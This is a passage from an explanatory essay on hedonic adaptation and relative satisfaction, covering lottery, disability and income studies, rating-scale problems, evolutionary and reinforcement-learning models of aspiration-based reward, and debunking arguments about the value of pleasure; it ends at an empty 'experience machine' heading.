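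This supports a change view in which the reward depends on how far the food moves the body towards the target set by its needs. A person who stays on target gets nothing, as Plato thought. Expectation makes no difference, so the same meal gives a reward of 36 again tomorrow if the person is back at 4.

But sugar tastes good before it reaches the blood. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a food will help the body. Pleasure would then depend on an estimate that could be wrong, as it is with artificial sweeteners.

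In this model, an agent that discounts future rewards would also lose by staying hungry for the sake of eating, as the people Socrates laughed at wanted to do. If it lets its distance from its targets rise from 0 to 36, it gets a reward of −36, and if it eats its way back at the next step, it gets 36. With a discount factor of 0.9, the meal is worth only 32.4 in advance, so the plan loses 3.6. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, as long as the agent discounts future rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its targets over time.

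Basing reward on changes in the body's distance from its target state is a sensible way to train an animal, but that reward is a doubtful match for pleasure and pain. Without discounting, the rewards over any day that ends with the body in the same state as it began add up to zero, whether the person snacked comfortably or went hungry until midnight. And if someone's hunger is severe but steady, the distance doesn't change and the reward is zero, although they feel terrible. It seems more likely that being far from the target feels bad in itself.

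Cabanac's findings show that pleasantness depends on need, but they don't require the formula. A warm room might simply feel good to a cold person for as long as they were cold. Pleasure would then depend on the present state of the room and the body, without any comparison to a moment earlier. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter could keep someone's body slightly too warm while running cool water over their hand. If the water kept feeling good even though their body temperature wasn't falling, the pleasure could not come from an actual return to the target, though it might still come from a mistaken prediction of one.

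Needs can also change what an animal wants before it has had a chance to learn. The essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* describes experiments in which animals that were short of salt for the first time went straight for salt water they had previously disliked. Dudhabhate and Costa mention evidence that the dopamine response to a particular reward also weakens immediately when that reward is made less valuable to the animal.

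A learner that stores only one value estimate for salt water would have to taste it again to discover that it had become good. One solution is to store a separate estimate for each kind of reward and weight each one by current need. If a lever leads to 5 units of salt, and the weight on salt changes from −1 to 1, the estimated return from pressing the lever immediately changes from −5 to 5. One reader of the essay preferred another explanation, that the animal might imagine the salt and react to that. Either way, the animal is pursuing something that has never given it pleasure, so past pleasure can't be the only thing that determines what it wants.

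## Does happiness return to its old level when life stays better or worse?

A monkey's dopamine neurons stop reacting to juice after several days of training, because the monkey has learned to expect it. If happiness worked the same way, people whose lives became permanently better or worse would eventually feel much as they did before. Brickman and Campbell proposed in 1971 that emotions do adjust to circumstances, much as the nose adjusts to a smell. In their view, people chase a promotion believing it will make them happier, but the gain wears off and they chase another. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill.

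In the original hedonic treadmill theory, people return to being neither happy nor unhappy. Defining happiness as prediction error implies the same for anyone who knows what to expect from their life, so evidence against the treadmill is also evidence against that definition.

### The lottery winners and the accident victims

The most famous evidence for the treadmill came in 1978, when Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas. The winners were not significantly happier. The researchers also studied people with spinal cord injuries, and many psychologists came to believe that these people were nearly as happy as everyone else.

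The study is weak evidence for either conclusion. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, converted its result into a gain of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. For the average prize of $1.18 million in 2011 prices, that is a gain of about 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of nearly 0.75. The study had so few winners that it could easily have missed a large effect.

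The 1978 data did show a large effect among the injured. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) calculated from those data that the injured group was about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average injured person was less happy than about 77% of the comparison group. Later reviews of spinal cord injury found similar gaps, but they appeared mostly in rehabilitation journals that psychologists studying adaptation rarely cited.

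People with serious injuries often report more happiness than outsiders would guess. This shows that outsiders guess badly, but not that the injured have returned to their old level of happiness. Researchers can't tell without knowing how happy people were before the injury, and the 1978 study didn't measure this. The lottery comparison has the same problem, because people who buy lottery tickets may differ from the people in the phone book they were compared with.

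### Following the same people for years

In panel studies, researchers solve this problem by asking the same people the same questions every year. Some members of a large panel will marry, lose a job or become disabled, and the researchers can then compare their answers from before and after. Diener and colleagues review several such studies, mostly from a representative German panel. The answers are about life satisfaction, so they show how people judge their lives, not how they feel.

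Marriage comes closest to what the treadmill theory predicts. On average, people became more satisfied around the time of the wedding and then returned fairly quickly to their earlier level. After the death of a husband or wife, satisfaction took about eight years to return almost to its earlier level. Divorce and unemployment also had long-lasting effects. People who had lost a job remained less satisfied even after they found another one, which Diener and colleagues say nobody has explained.

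People adapted very little to disability. Lucas used two nationally representative panels to follow people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Those with a certified disability of 100% ended up 1.2 standard deviations below their earlier level of happiness.

Average satisfaction returned to its old level after marriage, but many individuals' satisfaction did not. Some people were still more satisfied many years after their wedding, and others were less satisfied. These changes varied nearly as much from person to person as satisfaction had before marriage. The people who were least satisfied beforehand tended to gain the most, perhaps because the others already had plenty of company.

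People's feelings may recover faster than their judgements of their lives. In a 1982 study of people with spinal cord injuries, Silver found strong negative emotions one week after the accident, but two months later happiness was the strongest emotion. Happiness could be their strongest emotion and still be weaker than before the accident. Diener and colleagues list whether moods adapt faster than life satisfaction as an open question.

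### Winning $100,000

People don't become disabled or get divorced at random, so even in a panel study, researchers can misidentify what caused a change in happiness. For example, a person might lose their job because they were already becoming depressed, and researchers might attribute the depression to the job loss. Lotteries avoid this problem if researchers compare people who had the same chance of winning.

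Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed Swedish lottery players in 2016, between 5 and 22 years after the draw, and received 3,362 responses. In one lottery, they compared each big winner with non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets. In the others, they compared people who had won prizes of different sizes in the same kind of draw. The survey's cover letter didn't mention lotteries, so it didn't prompt winners to think about their luck. The team published its analysis plan in advance.

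The table shows how much an extra $100,000 after tax changed people's answers. That was about two years' income for a typical household in the study.

| Measure | What the survey asked | Effect in standard deviations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied people were with their lives these days | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Financial satisfaction | How satisfied people were with their finances | 0.067 | 0.012 |
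| Happiness | How happy people were, "all things considered" | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Mental health | How often people had had certain good and bad feelings in the past two weeks | 0.013 | 0.016 |

The gain in life satisfaction is real but small, about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Complete disability in the panel studies lowered it by 32 times as much. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could be due to chance. The mental health questions are the closest of the four to hedonic wellbeing, since they are about recent feelings. The happiness question is partly a judgement, because its wording, "all things considered", leads people to assess their lives.

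The gain in life satisfaction showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, the effect was 0.058 standard deviations, larger than the average for the whole sample. Their gain in happiness was 0.038 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Early and late winners may differ in other ways, so these figures don't show that the effect grows over time. The study also can't show what happened in the first five years. Winners may have been thrilled for a few months and lost most of that feeling long before the survey.

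Winners tended to spend the money slowly, and many still had some of it a decade later. The lasting effect on their satisfaction was therefore the effect of continuing to be richer, which is the right test of adaptation. If they had spent everything in the first year, their satisfaction could have returned to its old level simply because they were no longer richer.

The Swedish result for happiness, 0.016 per $100,000, is almost the same as the 1978 result of 0.014. The comparison is rough because the Illinois prizes were much larger, and each extra dollar probably matters less to someone who has just won a million. But it suggests that the 1978 study may have been about right on money and happiness, and that its readers were wrong to treat a small, uncertain effect as no effect and to assume that life satisfaction would behave the same way.

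### Do richer people feel better from day to day?

Experience sampling comes closer to measuring feelings. Researchers message people at various times of day and ask how they feel at that moment. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used over a million such reports from employed adults in the United States. Average happiness rose in proportion to the logarithm of income, so doubling income went with the same gain whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000.

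This contradicted a well-known 2010 finding by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton that happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. They had used yes-or-no survey questions, such as whether people had experienced enjoyment during a lot of the previous day. At high incomes, the average score for good feelings was 89% of the maximum, so the questions couldn't distinguish happy people from very happy ones.

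Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to resolve the disagreement, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they reanalysed the experience sampling data and concluded that happiness levels off at an income of about $100,000 only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. For those at the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below that income to 0.34 above it. For the happiest people, it became steeper. The researchers suggested that money can't relieve some kinds of misery, such as bereavement or depression.

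The levelling off may not be real. *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) points out that the collaborators took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study and fitted a separate line on each side of it. The two lines didn't have to meet, and for the unhappiest people the model had happiness jump suddenly at $100,000, which makes little sense. When Arslan let the data determine the shape, a curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line. If happiness does level off, it may do so only above $200,000, where the data included few people.

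Differences in happiness between income levels are small, whatever the shape of the relationship. In the experience sampling data, Killingsworth and colleagues found that the typical person with a household income of $250,000 was about five points out of 100 happier than the typical person with $15,000, or a little over one point for each doubling of income. They also cite Kahneman and Deaton's estimate that a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy in Their Daily Lives?* cites analyses of American time-use surveys and German panel data that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

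If only improvements felt good, people who had been rich for years should feel no better than anyone else, so even a small gap would be evidence against the change view. But these studies compare different people at one time. Happier people may earn more because they are happier, and people with high incomes may get more pay rises. In the Swedish lottery study, Lindqvist and colleagues converted prizes into yearly income and found that the effect on happiness was only about a third of the difference between richer and poorer people in the same study. If that were also true of the American data, money would account for less than two of the five points.

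### The same number for a different feeling

All of these results depend on people using the scale consistently. Suppose a keen hiker rates her happiness at 8 out of 10, loses the use of her legs, and a few years later gives the same answer. She may feel as good as she used to, or she may feel worse but now use 8 for a day without pain, when it used to mean a day in the mountains. Either way, her answers would look like complete adaptation.

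The problem also affects comparisons between people. *The influence of evolution on subjective well-being* (Dézèque, 2022) mentions poor fishermen in Bangladesh who may report as much wellbeing as wealthy Westerners. Dézèque says we might be suspicious of the conclusion that nobody should seek wealth for the sake of happiness. The fishermen may be as happy as the Westerners, or they may be judging their lives by a different standard.

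This kind of rescaling usually makes lasting effects look smaller. A lottery winner who has discovered how good a holiday can be may reserve 10 for days like that and give an ordinary good day a lower score than before. An injured person who has discovered how bad life can get may give an ordinary bad day a higher score. Rescaling therefore doesn't easily explain the reported drop in happiness after disability, because the real drop would probably be larger. Reported recovery after widowhood is easier to doubt, because rescaling could account for some of it.

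A lasting drop in life satisfaction could still be larger than the drop in how people feel from day to day. Someone who uses a wheelchair may think of it when asked to judge their whole life, even if they spend most of the day thinking about work or football. Kahneman and Thaler have argued that circumstances affect wellbeing as long as they keep drawing attention. Asking people how they feel at random moments reduces this problem, because the question doesn't prompt them to think about their circumstances.

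Researchers have several ways of detecting rescaling. They can ask people to rate the same short description of somebody else's life before and after becoming disabled. If people rate it higher afterwards, they have probably become more generous with the scale. Researchers can also ask people to rate their earlier happiness again on the scale as they now use it, though people may misremember how they felt. Questions about how often someone felt sad or enjoyed themselves leave less room for interpretation than a number out of 10, but people can mean different things by "often" too.

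Behaviour provides a check that doesn't depend on a rating scale. In earlier work on Swedish lottery winners, Lindqvist and colleagues found that winning reduced people's use of prescribed mental health drugs by 0.023 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.007. This is close to the 0.013 improvement in the mental health questionnaire and much less likely to be due to chance. It suggests money makes people feel slightly better over the long run, although people can stop taking a drug for other reasons.

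Even if nobody changes how they use the scale, the steps between the numbers may also not be equal. Suppose one person's answer rises from 5 to 6 and another's falls from 9 to 8. The average answer stays the same, but if the step from 8 to 9 represents a bigger difference in feeling than the step from 5 to 6, average happiness has fallen. In principle, treating some steps as larger and others as smaller can reverse the results of a survey.

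Lindqvist and colleagues calculated how far they would have to stretch the scale to remove the effect of winning on life satisfaction. The gap between the 0.1th and 1st percentiles of satisfaction would have to be more than 100 times as large as the gap between the 10th and the 99.9th. Nearly all the variation in satisfaction would then be among the most miserable 1% of people, which is hard to believe, so unequal steps on the scale probably don't explain the result. But this check assumes that winners and non-winners use the scale in the same way, so it can't detect rescaling.

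### When the standard doesn't catch up

The lasting effects of disability are hard to explain on a pure change view. Seven years after becoming disabled, a person is no worse off than the year before, and they know what their body can do. Perhaps some part of them still expects to walk, but if gut-level expectations can stay wrong for seven years despite daily evidence, they can't also explain why the pleasure of a wedding fades so quickly.

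A better defence of the change view is that people compare their state with other people's lives or with their own bodily needs, rather than with the past or an expectation. A disabled person may still be worse off than the people around them, and a lottery winner may still be richer than the neighbours. Bodily needs don't fade with experience, so pain or exhaustion can feel bad every day. A change view that allows all of these standards can accommodate almost any lasting effect. But if the standard stays fixed, what people feel depends on how good their present state is compared with that standard, and over the years this is hard to distinguish from the level view.

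A signal that mixes reward with surprise, like the one Dubey and colleagues use, fits these findings more easily. After a permanent loss, it drops sharply, then partly recovers as expectations adjust, settling below its old level. Satisfaction follows this pattern after widowhood. To fit the disability results, reward would need much more weight relative to surprise. People may therefore adapt to different events to different degrees, in which case one set of weights could not describe them all.

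### Returning to baseline doesn't prove the change view

Average satisfaction goes up with marriage, then comes back down while people are still married. This seems to support the change view, but a regulated level would also return to normal. Body temperature, for example, returns to about 37°C after a hot bath because the body cools itself down. The brain could regulate happiness similarly, by damping good feelings that go on for too long and relieving bad ones.

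The two explanations can predict the same figures. Suppose a person's happiness is normally 70 out of 100, and a new job makes life better by 10 points.

- On the change view, happiness is 70 plus the difference between the new job and what the person is used to. If they get used to 10% of the remaining difference each month, their happiness goes from 80 to 79 and then to 78.1.
- On the regulation view, happiness is 70 plus 10, minus a correction by the brain. If the correction grows each month by 10% of the amount by which happiness exceeds 70, happiness also goes from 80 to 79 and then to 78.1.

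Researchers couldn't distinguish these explanations by measuring happiness alone, however long they tracked it. They would also have to ask what people now regard as normal. On the change view, someone whose happiness has returned to 70 must have become used to the new job. If they still find it far better than they expect a job to be, yet their happiness has returned to 70, regulation is the better explanation.

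### Why are some people always happier than others?

Classical theories assumed that a person's set point, or baseline, depends mainly on inherited factors, according to *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018). There is some evidence for a genetic influence, since identical twins who grew up apart are much more alike in wellbeing than non-identical twins who grew up apart.

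For most people, the set point is above neutral. Diener and colleagues report that in about three quarters of the groups in one review, people had more good feelings than bad ones. In a large international survey, 80% of people said they were very or quite happy. Someone who thinks happiness is prediction error could reply that the neutral point on a questionnaire is arbitrary, so an average error of zero might correspond to "quite happy".

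That reply can't explain why one person is consistently happier than another. If both have accurate expectations, they should be equally happy on average, and Daswani and Leike concede that their definition doesn't account for such differences. Some of the differences may come from how people use the scale, but it seems unlikely that all of them do, since personality predicts wellbeing better than age, income or any other single demographic factor, even when somebody else assesses it.

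Set points can also move. Fujita and Diener followed Germans for 17 years and compared each person's average life satisfaction in the first five years with their average in the last five. The average had changed significantly for 24% of them, and for 9% it had moved by about two standard deviations or more. Different aspects of wellbeing can also change separately, so a person may have several set points. In an Australian panel, how often people felt bad was more stable over the years than how often they felt good.

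Stable differences in happiness between people are also a problem for the simplest level view, on which happiness depends only on how good a person's circumstances are. Two people with similar jobs, health and families can differ greatly in happiness. The level view can allow for this if the same dinner or job gives one person more pleasure than it gives another. Temperament may work like a constant added to every reward. A cheerful person and a gloomy one could then learn the same things and behave the same way, and nothing in their experience would bring their happiness closer together.

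## Why would evolution make satisfaction relative?

People who get used to a better salary lose some of the pleasure they worked for. Feeling good helped our ancestors leave descendants only as far as it led them to act in ways that did so, so this loss need not be a flaw. Economists and computer scientists have built models in which a creature makes better choices if its satisfaction depends on a comparison.

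### Feelings with a limited range

In the economics paper *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005; final version 2007), Rayo and Becker treat happiness as an instrument for measuring which action is better. Their example is a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. She knows things about today's trees that evolution could not have built into her, so inherited instructions about where to go would be no use. Instead, she inherits how happy each harvest makes her, and she picks the tree from which she expects the most happiness.

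Rayo and Becker then add two limits. A brain has a finite number of neurons, so her happiness has a maximum and a minimum. She also can't tell two options apart if the happiness she expects from them differs by too little. If she could detect any difference, any scale would work as long as more fruit felt better. If her happiness had no bounds, a steep enough scale would make every difference big enough to feel.

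Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she can't feel differences smaller than 1. The best tree yields 50 fruit on average and the next best yields 46, but luck makes each harvest vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 10. If her happiness is a tenth of the harvest, she can expect 5 from the best tree and 4.6 from the other. The difference of 0.4 is too small to feel, so she can't tell which tree is better. Finding a better scale takes three steps.

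1. For each possible harvest, work out which tree makes it more likely. Harvests above 48 are more likely from the better tree, and harvests below 48 from the worse one.
2. Give every harvest above 48 the full 10 points and every harvest below it 0. Any other scoring would bring the two trees' averages closer together.
3. Compare the averages. The better tree beats 48 about 58% of the time and the other about 42%, so she expects 5.8 points from one and 4.2 from the other. She can feel that difference.

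If she could feel smaller differences, the trees she might confuse with the best one would be closer to it in value, and the step would move towards 50. So the best signal is steepest around the outcome she should expect if she chooses well.

One more piece of fruit doesn't take a person from misery to ecstasy. Rayo and Becker show that the sudden jump in happiness in their model becomes an S-shaped curve if extreme feelings strain the body. The jump is also less abrupt if the person sometimes knows that the standard is too easy or too hard to beat.

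### Why the scale has to move

Suppose a rainy season adds 50 fruit to every harvest. Both trees then yield more than 48 almost every time, so she expects nearly 10 points from either and has no reason to prefer the better one. If the step moves up to 98, the difference between the trees is 1.6 points again.

The best place for the step depends on what predicts the harvest. If good conditions tend to last, her previous harvest is a good forecast, so she gets used to what she has. If everyone in the village has the same weather, her neighbours' harvests show how much of her own was due to the weather. In this model, habituation and comparison with peers are both ways of forecasting her harvest.

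When luck persists and the whole village also shares some of it, the best reference point is:

reference point = own last harvest + (neighbours' harvest now − neighbours' last harvest)

Suppose she gathered 40 last season while her neighbours averaged 50, and they now average 80. Her reference point is her own last harvest plus the rise in her neighbours' average, or 40 + 30 = 70. A harvest of 75 pleases her even though it is below her neighbours' average, because she is used to being behind. The German pay data fit this, since the extra satisfaction from earning more than comparable workers disappeared within two years.

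If a person always chooses well, the gap between her harvest and the reference point depends only on luck. Her average happiness is therefore the same in every season, however rich she becomes. Daswani and Leike reached a similar conclusion about prediction errors. The lasting effects of disability on happiness are a problem for both conclusions.

There also seems to be a loophole, because she could gather less this season to make the next one feel like an improvement. If the reference point is last season's harvest, gathering ten fewer now leaves her ten lower relative to this season's reference point and ten higher relative to next season's. If she discounts the future at all, this leaves her worse off overall. Basing the reference point on what she could have gathered would close the loophole completely.

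### Ten levels of satisfaction

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe a related model that can be pictured as a ten-point scale. A person can feel only ten levels of satisfaction and has to guess when choosing between two outcomes on the same level. The problem is where to put the nine borders between levels.

If outcomes are equally likely anywhere between 0 and 100, the borders that minimise mistakes are at 10, 20, 30 and so on. Two outcomes then share a level 10% of the time, and the person guesses wrong in half of those cases, so 5% of choices are mistakes. If life improves and all outcomes fall between 80 and 100, the old scale uses only levels 9 and 10, and mistakes rise to 25%. Moving the borders to 82, 84, 86 and so on brings mistakes back to 5%, but an outcome of 85, which used to feel like a 9, now feels like a 3.

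The borders can move without the person knowing the odds. Whenever an outcome lands on a level, its borders move slightly closer together, so the levels that come up most often become narrower. Robson and Robalino simulated this rule, with outcomes improving permanently a fifth of the way through. Average satisfaction jumped and then sank back to where it had been.

If life keeps improving at a steady rate, the borders lag behind, so satisfaction stays higher than it would in an unchanging world but doesn't keep rising. Robson and Robalino suggest that this could help explain the Easterlin paradox, in which people with higher incomes are typically more satisfied, but there is less evidence that satisfaction rises as whole countries grow richer.

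Minimising the number of mistakes treats all mistakes as equally bad. *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (Netzer, 2009) instead uses biological fitness as the objective, so the scale should be steepest where choices are frequent and mistakes do serious harm.

Suppose nine harvests in ten fall between 80 and 100, and the tenth can be anything from 0 to 80. The scale that produces the fewest mistakes has a single level for everything below 80, so a harvest of 5 feels the same as one of 75. This confusion would be rare but might be fatal. Netzer's objective favours more levels for poor harvests, which may be why severe hunger feels urgent even to people who are nearly always well fed.

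All these models explain why a signal that guides choice should be relative, but pleasure may not be that signal. Robson and Robalino are confident that the brain contains such a signal but more tentative about whether people feel it as pleasure. Part of their evidence is that the response of monkeys' dopamine neurons to unexpected juice closely matched the juice's value to the monkeys, as inferred from their choices between gambles. But dopamine seems to have more to do with learning and wanting than with enjoyment.

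Schkade and Kahneman found that students in Michigan and Los Angeles reported similar life satisfaction, but the Michigan students predicted that people in Los Angeles would be more satisfied. Schkade and Kahneman called this an illusion. Robson and Samuelson replied that the prediction might still be the right basis for deciding whether to move, even if it is wrong about how satisfied people will be after moving. They argued that once people have moved, their readjusted feelings are the right basis for further decisions.

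### Rewarding something other than the goal

Satisfaction might also be relative because creatures have limited time to learn. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced the optimal reward framework, which can be used to study this. A designer chooses a measure of success and gives agents many different reward functions to learn from. Each agent spends its lifetime in sample worlds, and the designer keeps the reward function that led to the most success. That function can differ from the measure of success.

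Real agents have limited knowledge and computing power. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, argues that a well-designed reward can partly make up for those limits. An agent that already knew the best thing to do in every situation would gain nothing from a different reward.

An example from Robson and Robalino shows how much a limited learner can lose by using the true goal, offspring, as its reward. Option A leads to two offspring two thirds of the time and one otherwise. Option B reverses these odds. One animal tries each option once, keeps whichever produced more offspring, and picks at random after a tie. It will end up with B a third of the time, while an animal born preferring A never makes that mistake.

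### Foraging in a small world

Dubey and colleagues used this framework to test relative rewards. They tried 1,330 ways of weighting the objective reward, how it compared with expectation, and how it compared with an aspiration level. They also varied the aspiration level, and measured success only by the objective reward the agents collected.

The agents lived in a grid of 49 squares with walls, some poison and a few traps that were hard to leave. They got 1 unit for every step on the food square, lost 1 for every step on poison and got nothing elsewhere. The table shows the average total for the best agent of each type. The agents' lifetimes differed between worlds, so the totals are comparable only within a row.

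| World | Objective reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, and the agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food stays put, but each meal sends the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Larger grid, with each meal sending the agent to a random square | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

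Comparison produced most of the benefit. Suppose an agent is in a corridor of four squares with food at the far end, and its estimate for every square starts at zero. Without an aspiration, it gets nothing from the empty squares, so its estimates stay at zero and it wanders back and forth. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 gets −0.95 from an empty square and lowers its estimate of that square. The squares it hasn't visited are still at zero, so it moves on until it finds the food, where it gets 0.05 per step and stays.

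As shown earlier, shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't change the best behaviour in an endless task, so the best behaviour is the same for both agents. The comparing agent finds it sooner because its initial estimates of zero are too optimistic. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a fixed aspiration of 0.9, it should make exactly the same choices as a plain agent that starts out estimating a return of 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 90, from every action. Dubey and colleagues conclude from their tests that comparison can't be reduced to optimistic starting estimates. That is puzzling, because their learning rule makes the two equivalent when the aspiration is fixed.

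It also matters for the change view, because an agent with a fixed aspiration never gets used to anything. If its food doubled, its satisfaction would rise and stay up, as it would on the level view. The part of the reward that fades is the comparison with expectation, which barely helped on its own in the worlds where the food stayed in the same place.

Expectation was more useful when the food moved. In the corridor, an agent that stays on the food square and gets 1 per step eventually estimates its return at 100. When the food disappears, that estimate takes a long time to fall, and the agent keeps waiting at an empty square. With an aspiration of 0.95, the estimate settles at 5. If the agent also subtracts its expectation, with both weights at 1, the estimate Q settles where

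Q = 0.05 + (1 − Q) + 0.99Q

which gives about 1.04. This agent soon gives up on the old square and starts searching. If human habituation evolved for the same reason, it prevents people from becoming so attached to a good thing that they can't move on when it goes.

### Too much ambition

In the first world, the comparing agent collected the most food but was dissatisfied on balance. It got 2,097 units over 2,500 steps, 153 fewer than the 2,250 it needed to meet its aspiration of 0.9 per step. The plain agent found much less food, but its subjective reward was positive overall.

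Raising the aspiration further does more harm than good. In the second world, agents with very high aspirations collected less food and had very negative subjective rewards, because everything they tried seemed bad. Agents with very low aspirations were too easily satisfied. With an aspiration of −0.1, an agent gets a subjective reward of 0.1 from every empty square, so it will probably stay where it is and never find the food.

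In the larger grid, even a low aspiration eventually harmed the agent's performance. Dubey and colleagues studied this in a simpler version, where every meal sent the agent back to the start. The agent's estimates for the empty squares there sank with each visit, until it began to avoid the food. One agent learned to take three steps to the food from a neighbouring square instead of one. Adding expectation to the reward helped because an empty square that the agent expected to be bad then seemed slightly better than expected, which stopped the estimate from sinking further. Lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through the agent's life also worked.

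Dubey and colleagues then gave agents a choice of ten slot machines. When the average payouts drifted at random, the best strategy they found was to keep raising the aspiration. An agent that did this collected 34,609 units, compared with 32,220 for the plain agent and 30,880 for an agent with a fixed aspiration. But its subjective reward kept falling as its objective reward grew. When all ten machines were about equally good, comparison made the agents less satisfied without helping them choose.

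Dubey and colleagues call these agents unhappy because the paper treats subjective reward as happiness, which they acknowledge blurs the distinction between liking and wanting. Negative subjective reward makes an agent leave an empty square. In a person, it could correspond to restlessness without any loss of pleasure in what they have. People might also change their own aspirations once they were doing well enough, which these agents could not do.

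### From useful to evolved

A trait can be useful without having evolved for that use. Dubey and colleagues searched through possible rewards and kept the best, whereas natural selection changes what already exists in small steps and can get stuck at a local optimum. Rayo and Becker acknowledge this difficulty but show that it doesn't arise in their model, where the only local optimum is also the best overall. They also limit their claim to the conditions in which our hunter-gatherer ancestors lived.

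In *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, Gao and Edelman (2016) simulated natural selection among 400 agents that searched for food. The half that did best in each generation left offspring with the same traits. An agent's momentary happiness depended partly on the food it found and partly on how its happiness compared with that of eight others. When food was scarce, agents that gave comparison a weight of 80% dominated after about 40 generations. When food was plentiful, agents with weights of 20% and 40% did best. However, Gao and Edelman write in the abstract that comparison is more harmful when food is scarce, which contradicts these results, so the study is weak evidence either way.

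Another difficulty is that an agent can be made to explore without dissatisfaction. With slot machines whose odds never changed, a standard method that gives a bonus to rarely tried machines collected 4,876 units, compared with 4,649 for an agent with a fixed aspiration and 4,384 for the plain agent. The bonus method did worse than the comparing agents after a sudden change in the odds, but it isn't designed for changing odds. Curiosity could also make an animal explore, and Dubey and colleagues think real animals probably use both curiosity and comparison.

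Relative satisfaction could also be a by-product. Rayo and Becker compare the moving reference point to a pupil that widens in the dark, and they cite evidence that brain responses weaken when a stimulus continues. If much of the brain works like this, satisfaction might fade for the same reason that people stop noticing a smell, whether or not the fading helps them choose.

Rayo and Becker's explanation makes a prediction that the by-product explanation doesn't. If people compare themselves with others to judge their own choices, they should care most about people affected by the same luck. A farmer should mind being outdone by a neighbor who had the same rain more than by an equally familiar farmer in a different climate. An experimenter could test this with a game in which some players face the same random shocks and others face separate ones. If players' happiness depended just as much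 on the winnings of people who faced separate shocks, comparison would probably have some other origin, such as competition for status.

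## If pleasure is a signal, would a future with more of it be better?

A fuel gauge is useful because it shows how much petrol is left, so jamming the needle on full doesn't improve the car. If pleasure evolved as a gauge of what was good for our ancestors, filling the future with pleasure could be a similar mistake.

In *Against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, Pianalto (2009) argues that pleasure isn't valuable in itself. In his view, it evolved to track what improves a creature's wellbeing and to motivate the creature to pursue it, so its value depends on its connection with other goods. He applies the same reasoning to pain.

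But something can be useful and also valuable in itself. People who own watches may still love the sound of church bells marking the hours. Some people feel pain in a limb they have lost, which is an awkward case for Pianalto because the pain gives them no useful information, yet it can be as bad as the pain of a broken leg. Pianalto could reply that pain usually signals harm, but that isn't why these patients want it to stop.

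### Can evolution explain away the goodness of pleasure?

People are sure that pleasure is good. Another argument, called a debunking argument, is that evolution would have made them sure of this whether or not it was true.

1. Our ancestors' pleasures mostly came from things that helped them leave descendants, such as food, warmth and sex, so those who treated pleasure as good left more of them.
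2. That would have happened whether or not pleasure was really good.
3. So people's confidence that pleasure is good is not evidence that it is.

Pleasure may still be valuable, but we need a better reason to think so, just as someone who thinks they live on the safest street in town needs a better reason than an estate agent's word.

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and some of them use evolution to dismiss the common belief that parents may put their own children first. Natural selection would have produced that belief whether or not it was true. This kind of debunking is risky for utilitarians because the same goes for the belief that suffering is bad. If they can defend that belief, parents may be able to defend putting their own children first in a similar way.

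Hedonists can reply that people know pleasure is good from experiencing it. A person can be wrong about whether a lemon is yellow, but hardly about whether it looks yellow to them, and goodness may likewise be part of how pleasure feels. Katz finds it hard to see how anyone could discredit this kind of knowledge. Debunkers often say that people project their emotions onto the world, as when someone feels disgust at a harmless act and concludes that it is wrong. But someone who judges their pleasure to be good is judging the feeling itself, so there seems to be no room for that mistake.

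Some philosophers base their whole case for hedonism on the claim that we can tell pleasure is good by looking inward. People disagree so widely about morality that many of their moral beliefs must be false, which suggests that the ways people form these beliefs are unreliable. If looking inward is reliable, we can still trust the belief that pleasure is good, even if we can't trust other moral beliefs.

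The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the argument from direct access a bad one, and so muddled that it may not express an intelligible position. One difficulty is that "good" has two meanings here. "This bath feels good" describes an experience. It doesn't obviously follow that the future should contain as many such baths as possible, which is a claim about what people ought to do, and it isn't clear that anyone could observe its truth by taking a bath. Delon also argues, in *Strangers to ourselves*, that introspection doesn't rescue the belief that suffering is bad in itself. People's introspective reports conflict, too. Plato and Epicurus, for example, disagreed about whether a calm without pain feels like anything.

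A hedonist might do better to question the second step. If how pleasure feels had played no part in drawing animals to food, natural selection could just as easily have produced animals that ate in agony. So the felt goodness of pleasure probably helped draw them to food, and any explanation of why people believe pleasure is good should include it. A debunker can answer that the pull towards food was enough to make animals eat, and that "goodness" is only our name for that pull. The evidence that animals can like sugar without seeking it counts against that answer, though not decisively.

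Evolution therefore gives us little reason to doubt that a warm bath is good for the bather. But the claim that only pleasure is good is much harder to support by introspection.

### The experience machine

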